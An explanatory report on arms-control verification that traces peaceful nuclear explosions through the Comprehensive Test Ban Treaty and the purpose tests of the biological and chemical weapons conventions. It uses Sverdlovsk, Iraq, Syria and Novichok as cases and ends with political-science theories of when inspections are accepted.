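The observers had to confirm that conditions at the site were consistent with the stated peaceful purpose, for example that somebody was building a canal. But their judgement mattered much less than before, because if they were wrong about the canal, the Soviet Union would have gained eight explosions of a size that it could lawfully have fired at its own test site.

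The scheme was ingenious, but nobody ever tried it on a peaceful explosion. The treaties did not take effect until December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion, and neither country has carried one out since, according to *PNE Treaty*, a guide from the American non-profit NTI. So nobody knows whether a host would have let foreign observers work freely for weeks beside its nuclear explosives. Ford could still fairly call the agreement a milestone, because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to allow such observers on its territory.

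By 1990 the two sides had also replaced the original protocol with a stricter one, which gave each side the right to inspect explosions above 35 kilotons on site, and to measure shock waves and use local seismometers above 50. A group of explosions could together exceed 150 kilotons only if the two sides first agreed on procedures for measuring each charge. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1976) also limits explosions in large cavities, which can muffle the seismic signal. It also states the location rule, under which all underground nuclear explosions outside the national test sites count as peaceful.

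### Why an equal limit could not survive a complete ban

The equal limit worked because weapon tests remained legal, so a laboratory gained nothing by disguising one as a peaceful explosion. If governments banned weapon tests, even a small peaceful explosion would teach designers something they had no other lawful way to learn. Equal treatment would then require banning peaceful explosions too. The White House's 1976 booklet listed peaceful explosions as one of two critical problems that a complete ban would have to solve, along with verification.

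Governments began to address the problem seriously in January 1994, when the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva, started negotiating a comprehensive test ban. The forum decided by consensus, so a single state could hold up the rest, and China did so over peaceful nuclear explosions.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) gives the fullest account of the talks. Rebecca Johnson reported on them from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organisations. She supported the ban and took part in some of the lobbying, but she sets out China's position in its own words. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that arms control should not stand in the way of peaceful science. He said China had a large population and little energy or mineral wealth per head, and could not permanently give up a technology that might prove useful. A Chinese general acknowledged that the American and Soviet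 programmes had ended amid environmental worries and with little economic return, but did not accept this as a reason to ban the technology.

China argued that its exception for peaceful explosions would not spread nuclear weapons, because only the five recognised nuclear powers could carry out such explosions, after a strict approval procedure and under international monitoring throughout. Many delegates assumed that China was holding on to the issue as a bargaining chip, but they became less sure as it kept pressing the point for months against nearly everyone else.

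India then made China's position more awkward by proposing to extend the privilege to any party that "had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion", a description that fitted only India, because of its 1974 test. Johnson thinks that India did not expect to succeed and wanted partly to cause trouble for a rival. The amendment also exposed a weakness in the Chinese proposal. If a state could gain the right to more explosions by calling a past one peaceful, states would again benefit from using that label. Pakistan, though close to China, opposed any exception.

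### The compromise that nearly passed

Early in 1996, Russia and Iran proposed compromises on peaceful nuclear explosions. Russia circulated the idea of a moratorium until someone found a way to conduct them without military benefit. Iran went further and presented a complete draft treaty in February, with a clause that let a state apply to carry out a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances. The explosion could go ahead if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved and inspectors verified that it was purely peaceful.

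Several governments that disliked peaceful explosions were tempted to accept the clause. They thought it would satisfy China without leading to any explosions, because no application would ever win four-fifths of the votes.

Disarmament groups disagreed because of what would happen before any vote. A state applying for permission would have to show that its explosive offered no military benefit. For that it would need a design, and producing one would require a team of nuclear weapons experts with laboratories and a budget. The exception would therefore give governments a lawful reason to pay for research into nuclear explosives, even if nobody ever detonated one. One group warned that the clause might prove "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories".

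This danger was probably modest for the five nuclear powers, which were already planning large research programmes to maintain their warheads without testing and would have kept their laboratories in any case. The objection is stronger for other countries. Iran's draft did not clearly restrict applications to the nuclear powers, and Iranian diplomats gave ambiguous answers when asked. If any member could apply, any member could claim to be doing the preparatory research, and inspectors would again have to determine what a team of bomb designers was really working on. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico came to agree, and by the end of March most delegations had turned against the proposal.

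China retreated in stages. It first offered to accept the other nuclear powers' wording for the main prohibition if a second article allowed peaceful explosions by consensus. The Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, included no such article in his draft treaty of 28 May. On 6 June Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful explosions, which later conferences would review. Canada, which had always opposed such explosions, then helped China turn this into wording the others could accept.

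### "Any other nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Article I prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wording that Australia had proposed in March 1995. The last four words extend the ban to nuclear explosions for any purpose, so establishing a violation would not require proving that an explosion was a weapon test.

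The same wording also settled a dispute over very small tests, which some nuclear powers had wanted to keep the right to conduct. In August 1995, France and the United States announced that they would accept the Australian text and read it as allowing no nuclear yield. The delegations never agreed on a definition of a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

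The boundary now depends on what physically happens, so an openly military experiment can be lawful and a clearly civilian one unlawful. Weapon scientists may use chemical explosives to compress plutonium and study how a warhead would behave, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction begins. The United States announced a programme of such "subcritical" tests in late 1995, during the talks, and several delegations complained. But an engineer may not use a nuclear charge to seal a burning gas well, as Soviet engineers did at Urtabulak.

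China's compromise survives in Article VIII, which covers reviews of the treaty. Any member may ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful underground nuclear explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must start work on an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". As the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII* explains, a member must then formally submit the proposed amendment, which goes through the ordinary amendment procedure. That procedure requires a second consensus, at a conference held specially to consider the amendment, before any such explosion can be allowed.

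A single government can therefore block the idea at either stage. Canada and the other opponents could consider the question closed, while China could say at home that it had kept the possibility open. The clause still requires an explosive with no military benefit, the same condition that critics had attacked in the Iranian and Russian proposals. Johnson argues that an amendment is too unlikely to justify any research on one. That seems right, though the argument depends on how difficult the procedure is, because nobody had found a way to meet the condition itself.

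### The scientists who objected

Some scientists thought governments were giving up a useful tool. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb and Plowshare, called the ban "a huge mistake" in the Los Angeles Times' *Some Scientists Question Ban on Peacetime Use of Nuclear Explosions*. He would have forbidden only secret tests. He predicted that nuclear explosions would be common in 20 or perhaps 200 years, and that people would find it hard to understand why anyone had avoided them.

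Vadim Simonenko, deputy head of a Russian nuclear laboratory, imagined underground explosions that would release stress in the earth's crust before it caused a major earthquake, and factories in space that would run on nuclear blasts. He also wanted to prepare for an asteroid on course for the earth. Many scientists who had studied that threat agreed that a nuclear explosion would be the most efficient defence if there was little warning. Johndale Solem, an American weapons scientist who had written about asteroids with Simonenko, saw no need for tests, since a country could launch several rockets in case one failed.

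The more modest claims for peaceful nuclear explosions are harder to dismiss. Russian scientists said the extra oil they recovered by setting off nuclear explosives in oil fields contained five to seven times as much energy as the explosives had released. Nordyke, the Livermore researcher who wrote the history of the Soviet programme, thought most uses were unworkable but saw a real economic case for creating underground storage, perhaps for oil beneath the North Sea. He still supported the ban because he thought its benefits for arms control outweighed the losses.

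Teller's alternative of open testing does not meet the main objection, because designers would still learn whether their device had worked. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had studied peaceful explosions for the American government, said that a different design would not stop anyone from dropping the device on a city. The ban did give up some benefits, but judging by the record of the American and Soviet programmes they were small, and negotiators were lucky that there was so little demand for peaceful explosions.

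### The ban in 2026

Thirty years later, the treaty is still not legally in force. It has 188 signatories, and in July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), published by the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to run the treaty. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

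This was foreseeable from the last weeks of bargaining. China, Russia and Britain insisted that the ban should not begin without India, Israel and Pakistan, even though India had made clear that it would not join. The ban was meant to cover everyone, and it gave each of 44 governments a veto over when it could begin, whereas the equal limit of 1976 had needed only two governments to accept it.

The legal position on peaceful nuclear explosions is untidy. The 1976 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union renews automatically every five years and still allows explosions of up to 150 kilotons. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 to interpret its promise of peaceful explosions in light of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but only once the ban takes effect. In practice, no government is offering or requesting such explosions.

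The present disputes are about weapon tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so. Russia and China denied it. In early 2026 the United States more specifically accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the ban, says the seismic data are inconclusive. An event that small might have been a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

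Unlike the argument over India in 1974, the argument over Lop Nur is about whether China set off a nuclear explosion, not why it might have. Better instruments or a site visit could settle it, although neither is easy to get. The CTBTO's monitoring network is already working and will eventually have 337 stations and laboratories, but the organization cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

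For now inspectors can only rehearse. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were in Namibia searching for traces of a fictional nuclear test. Some played the inspectors and others the suspected state, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, explained in Kommersant's interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Governments are also working on detection independently. In September the NNSA (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear blasts.

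The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites without waiting for the treaty. Something similar may be possible. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, though the administration's concerns go well beyond testing to the growth of China's arsenal.

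## What happened where treaties let purpose decide?

Diplomats wrote purpose into the rules on biological and chemical weapons while removing it from the rules on nuclear explosions. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, whether a flask of anthrax is lawful depends on what its owner intends to use it for. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

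### What the two texts prohibit

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) reproduces Article I of the biological treaty in *Biological Weapons Convention*. The article forbids members to make, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as vaccines do. The article also forbids weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use those agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The treaty does not list germs or set quantities. A laboratory may keep enough anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state that keeps a tonne has broken the treaty unless it can name a peaceful use for that much.

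Article II of the chemical treaty defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

The drafters had good reasons for choosing such a test. A list of banned substances goes out of date as soon as a chemist makes a new one. A flat ban on dangerous substances would also have stopped much ordinary work. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

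A rule based on purpose needs someone to judge purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody that job. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that the negotiators deliberately left out verification because it would have required inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and it assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

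### Biopreparat and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet government came to the opposite conclusion. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat made vaccines and medicines, but it also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people.

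The cover worked well because part of it was true. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much the same tanks, filters and trained staff as one that grows them for bombs, and satellite images can't show which microbe is in the tank.

The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology compound. When American officials asked about it the following year, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. This was plausible, since people do catch anthrax from infected livestock. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to defend this explanation, and several American scientists found them credible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

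After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to check. Two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team used interviews and records to work out where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the compound to the edge of the city. Livestock had died up to 50 kilometres away along the same line, which matched the wind direction that day.

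The investigation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths was good detective work, but its findings came out fifteen years after the deaths, and they established the source of the spores but not the army's purpose for them. A defensive laboratory might also spray anthrax at animals to test a vaccine. Testimony did more to settle the purpose. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, said in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. His government also admitted that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme despite the treaty.

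### What visitors could tell

By then Western officials had visited some Biopreparat sites. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Under pressure from London and Washington, the Soviet government let a joint British and American team into four sites in January 1991. The visitors saw very large fermenters and chambers for exposing animals to airborne germs. Their hosts said that all of it was for defence. The team left convinced that the programme was offensive, but it had found no weapon or stockpile.

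In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in a joint statement to let each other visit their non-military biological sites, and later their military ones. Western teams visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, a veterinary vaccine plant east of Moscow, they found hardened bunkers and room to grow viruses in far more eggs than a vaccine maker seemed to need.

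The visitors could reasonably conclude that Pokrov had been built for war. They couldn't tell whether anyone still planned to use it that way, because an abandoned weapons plant and one on standby look much alike. The Russians returned from their own visits with suspicions too. They pointed to a site in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics.

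The scheme broke down over access to military laboratories, and Western teams never got into the Russian ones. In 2021, nearly thirty years after Yeltsin's admission, outsiders were again arguing about what went on in those laboratories. The State Department said that year that Russia still had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Seventeen missing tonnes in Iraq

Inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. It set up a commission, UNSCOM, that could go anywhere, take samples and demand documents. Even so, Iraq denied for four years that it had ever produced biological weapons. It said its plant at Al Hakam made protein for animal feed.

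The inspectors' breakthrough came from foreign suppliers' invoices, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture that bacteria need to multiply, in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, which use small amounts to identify infections. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them almost two centuries, and growth medium keeps for only a few years. It had also come in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packs because the powder spoils after opening.

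When the inspectors asked to see the remaining growth medium, about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraqi officials said they had sent it to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it. By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM had told the Security Council it could find no civilian explanation, and on 1 July Iraq admitted it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. In August Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

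No single fact proved the case. Iraq offered an innocent explanation for each one, but the explanations became harder to believe together. Iraq was also a defeated country under sanctions, and no government has accepted inspections like these voluntarily.

### When defence looks like offence

A purpose test can also make legitimate work look like a violation. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects, which officials described as defensive.

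In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the Central Intelligence Agency had contractors build a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and test it with harmless substitutes. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from openly sold equipment, to see whether a terrorist group could do the same undetected. The factory made a harmless relative of anthrax. Russia had not handed over a sample of an anthrax strain that its scientists had genetically modified, so in Jefferson the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate the strain and test whether it could defeat the American vaccine.

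Government lawyers argued that all three were legal. Article I allows agents for "protective" purposes, the quantities were small, and nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without knowing what the threat does. On this view, the bomblet was not a weapon because it had no live agent and its makers wanted only to study it.

Critics, including some former American arms control officials, pointed out that the exception for protective work appears only in the first part of Article I, which deals with germs and toxins. The second part covers weapons and delivery systems designed for hostile use, without that exception, and Soviet engineers had designed the bomblet for such use. The critics also asked what American officials would have said if Iran had secretly built the same bomblet and called it research. The United States had also left these projects out of the yearly reports on biodefence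 work that treaty members had agreed to send each other.

Jefferson and Bacchus seem fairly easy to defend under the treaty. Clear Vision is much harder, because the lawyers had to rely on the builders' intentions, and the United States would hardly have accepted that argument from a rival. Officials had a real reason for secrecy, since publishing the results would have shown attackers what worked, but secrecy also deprived the United States of its best evidence of good faith.

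Russia has since used the same ambiguity. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, recounts that Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in 2022. After a formal meeting of treaty members in September, Russia said it had not received "exhaustive answers". Most governments did not believe the accusation. But under a pure purpose test the accused can never give an exhaustive answer, because the accuser can always point to another laboratory or suggest another motive for the work there.

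### What stood in for purpose

No one could observe purpose directly in any of these cases, so inspectors inferred it from other evidence, some of which was much more reliable than the rest.

Quantity was the best evidence of purpose, because an outsider can estimate the most that peaceful uses would require. Inspectors could estimate how much growth medium Iraq's hospitals used without knowing what its officials intended, and a surplus from 1988 showed that a weapons programme had existed. But the same arithmetic later misled people. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had never accounted for all the anthrax it could have made, and he treated the gap as a sign of hidden stocks. After the invasion, an American-led survey found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them in the early 1990s without keeping proper records,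 which would explain the gap.

Records were most useful when someone other than the suspected government held a copy. Iraq could not alter a foreign company's sales ledger to match any story it invented about its hospitals. In Sverdlovsk, the pathologists' hidden notes similarly provided a record that officials could not change.

Inspectors could learn little from equipment that industry also uses. Vaynman and Volpe quote the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who finds the capabilities for making biological weapons "virtually identical" to those of defensive programmes and legitimate companies. The Bacchus team bought what it needed without attracting attention, which supports his view. Equipment was informative only when it had no obvious civilian use, as with the bunkers at Pokrov.

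Secrecy was the weakest guide to purpose. The Soviet Union hid an offensive programme, the United States hid projects it believed were defensive, and before 2003 Iraq was evasive about weapons it no longer had. Specific false explanations, such as the stories about tainted meat and provincial hospitals, were more useful to investigators than silence because they could be tested.

### How the chemical treaty supplemented the purpose test

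The chemical treaty kept the purpose test but added measurable rules. It sorted the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, with stricter rules for those with fewer peaceful uses. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks members' declarations and inspects their plants.

| Schedule | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
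| 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | At most one tonne per country, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | For most precursors, declaration above one tonne a year at a plant and inspection above ten |
| 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year at a plant and inspection above 200 |

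The one-tonne ceiling lets inspectors establish a violation by weighing a government's sarin, without having to judge what it is for. A government with two tonnes has broken the treaty even if it intends to use all of it for testing gas masks.

Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. It may, however, "manage access", for example by locking away documents or covering equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

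Vaynman and Volpe ask why governments accepted such intrusive inspections for chemicals but not for biology, when civilian and military work are hard to tell apart in both. They attribute the difference mainly to commercial interests. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, had few secrets left for inspectors to reveal, and was used to government inspections. Its companers helped write the procedures. Biotechnology firms depended on unpublished discoveries and strongly opposed inspections. These commercial differences explain the contrast better than any difference between the weapons, though the Soviet Union's acceptance of on-site inspection in 1987 also mattered a great deal.

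Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. The purpose of these stocks was hardly in dispute, because their owners had declared them as weapons. The treaty's purpose test matters more for what governments do not declare.

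Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in a Damascus suburb and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on several towns.

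Chlorine shows why the drafters were right not to rely on lists. It is on none of the schedules, because the world needs enormous amounts of it for clean water and plastics, although Vaynman and Volpe give it as an example of a Schedule 3 chemical. Syria could lawfully own tonnes of it. Under Article II, it became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces intended to use it as one, but investigators could show that intent only after the forces had used it. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the organisation said it had more than a hundred suspected sites to examine.

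The treaty failed differently with Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

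Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time, so no member had to declare them by name. The purpose test still covered them, because smearing a nerve agent on a door handle was plainly not a permitted purpose. Members added the main Novichok families to Schedule 1 in 2019. But the attackers needed only a tiny amount, which a small laboratory can make and which inspectors who count tonnes were unlikely to find.

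Britain did not request a challenge inspection in Russia, and no other member requested one anywhere in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing and appear to clear the suspect. They have punished individuals instead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over Novichok and over the chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

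### Why the biological protocol collapsed

In 1995 members of the biological treaty began negotiating a protocol that would have given it some of the same provisions. Progress was slow. A draft from March 1997 (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) still had square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around the deadline for a country's first declaration and even around the word "verification". By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete compromise text. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations.

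On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes, and the negotiations stopped. He said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The United States also worried that other countries would use it to weaken export controls.

The Americans had some evidence for the first point. Their visits to Russia had left important questions open, and the Pentagon had just built a germ factory that no declaration would have revealed. Supporters of the protocol replied that it didn't have to catch everyone. Biopreparat and Al Hakam were large sites, and a government running one would have had to either declare it and risk a visit or hide it and risk being caught lying. The Americans wanted proof of compliance, while the supporters would have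 settled for making cheating harder and more expensive.

The protocol might well have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to run, but it would have hindered a small one much less. The disclosures of September 2001 gave critics another explanation for the American refusal, because random visits to biodefence laboratories would have been awkward for a government with undeclared projects.

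### The biological talks in 2026

For two decades, members of the Biological Weapons Convention discussed almost everything except verification. In 2022 they agreed to form a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group planned 60 days of work, including ten on compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. It decides by consensus among the treaty's members, who number 190 according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

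The United States then seemed to change its position. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

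Very little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published on The Trench by a long-standing observer of the talks, reports that American officials submitted no working paper to the group before holding a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He returned to verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it to AI.

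Some of these uses could help. Software that compares trade records with a country's medical needs might flag an order like Iraq's sooner than a person would. But it would rely on the same proxies as UNSCOM, and it could not reveal what happened inside an undeclared laboratory. Fluegel, who wants diplomats to take advantage of the American interest, also says that no expert sees a way for AI tools alone to close the gap. Better analysis of the data does not change the fact that drug makers and weapon makers use the same equipment and processes.

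The working group has made more progress on procedure than on inspection. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of their final report. The draft would create two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support cooperation. It would also create another working group to develop verification measures. The United States raised questions about calling such measures "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. The agreed text remains provisional until members accept the whole document.

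Delegates did settle most of what the new group may discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, on 21 August they accepted a Dutch compromise with three headings that follow the structure of Article I. The first covers prohibited activities, the second agents and toxins "including quantities", and the third equipment and means of delivery. Quantity and equipment would therefore be on the agenda, but delegates deliberately left open what experts should say about them. An earlier version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), also encouraged voluntary transparency exercises but acknowledged that these are "not a substitute" for verification.

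The group began its last scheduled week of talks on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

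## When have regimes banned a whole category of activity?

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory, although international inspectors have worked in uranium plants and chemical factories for decades. Vaynman and Volpe have a theory about why governments accept inspection of some dual-use technologies but not others. Where inspection fails, governments that still want a limit need a rule that doesn't require them to tell civilian activity from military activity, and the bluntest such rule is a ban on both.

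### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

The theory combines distinguishability and integration. Inspection is more necessary when distinguishability is low, because a violation can look like permitted activity, but high integration makes inspection riskier for the host, because inspectors see more than they need to.

To judge distinguishability, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether a technology's military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and how long it would take to convert one into the other. To judge integration, they ask how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is to adopt. They score the armed forces and the civilian economy separately.

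| Distinguishability | Integration | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to a treaty | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Low | Low | Treaties with intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | Treaties that rely on spying from afar or on tightly restricted visits | Warships, aircraft, tanks |
| Low | High | A "dead zone" where almost no treaty works | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 |

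They compared these expectations with the history of 24 weapons technologies. Five moved from one row to another over time, which made 29 episodes in all. They scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral.

Nuclear technology shows how the two properties interact. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear sites are few and separate from other activities, so inspectors learn little about the country's other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

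Chemical weapons also had a narrow military role, but the chemical industry is widespread, so the intrusive inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention fit the theory. Biology entered the dead zone in the 1950s, as molecular biology spread through industry. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention counts against the theory, although its lack of verification is roughly what the theory would predict. Governments have considered limits on cyber weapons but have agreed on none.

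Vaynman and Volpe's predictions have no clear failures, which deserves some suspicion. They scored the predictions themselves, from qualitative evidence, and one is loose enough to fit opposite outcomes. They expect technologies in the second row to pose a "severe but surmountable" problem of detection. A nuclear treaty with inspections therefore counts as support, and so does the collapse of talks on rockets in the 1960s, when the problem wasn't solved.

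Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as engines, electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone. Since no treaty limits them, including them would have made the theory look even better, but Vaynman and Volpe thought this would be misleading because governments have had little reason to want such treaties. They predict that attempts to control military AI will fail because AI will enable so many other systems, but this makes AI resemble the technologies they excluded.

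Allied inspections of German industry after the First World War suggest that civilian and military production can be hard to tell apart. The inspectors had to make sure that German industry was not producing arms, and they had orders to distinguish general machinery from machinery intended for war material. According to Vaynman and Volpe, many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and one firm disguised its artillery production as railway work.

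### The price of letting inspectors in

A government may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with a model in which one state may arm in secret and another may spy, inspect or attack.

Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit a year and has a one-in-ten chance of success each year. Compared with the treaty collapsing, success would leave the state 50 units better off, and keeping the treaty would leave it 10 units better off. Ignoring the discounting of future gains, a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 4 units (a tenth of 50, minus the cost of 1), before counting the risk to the treaty. The state loses the treaty's 10 units if the programme succeeds, because in the model everyone then sees the new weapon, or if the year's attempt fails and the other side notices it. Cheating is no longer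 worthwhile once the total chance of losing the treaty reaches 40 per cent, which happens when foreign spies have a one-in-three chance of noticing an unsuccessful attempt.

If a government's spies can't reliably detect cheating, the treaty needs inspectors. But inspectors may learn where the host's leaders sleep or how few of its tanks work, which would make an attack more attractive. If the access needed to deter cheating would reveal enough to tempt the other side to attack, no treaty can satisfy both governments.

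Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed the weakness of its forces, but the great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards. During the Cold War, the superpowers' agreements mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor from a distance.

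A category ban can ease the trade-off if outsiders can see the banned activity, because then no on-site inspections are needed. But it doesn't help inspectors find an activity that a government can hide in a basement.

### Rockets and satellites change places

Civilian and military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart as engineers redesign it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but according to a 1962 estimate, the space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". The Americans therefore asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

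Within a decade the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads, but still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. Missiles moved into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. In the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

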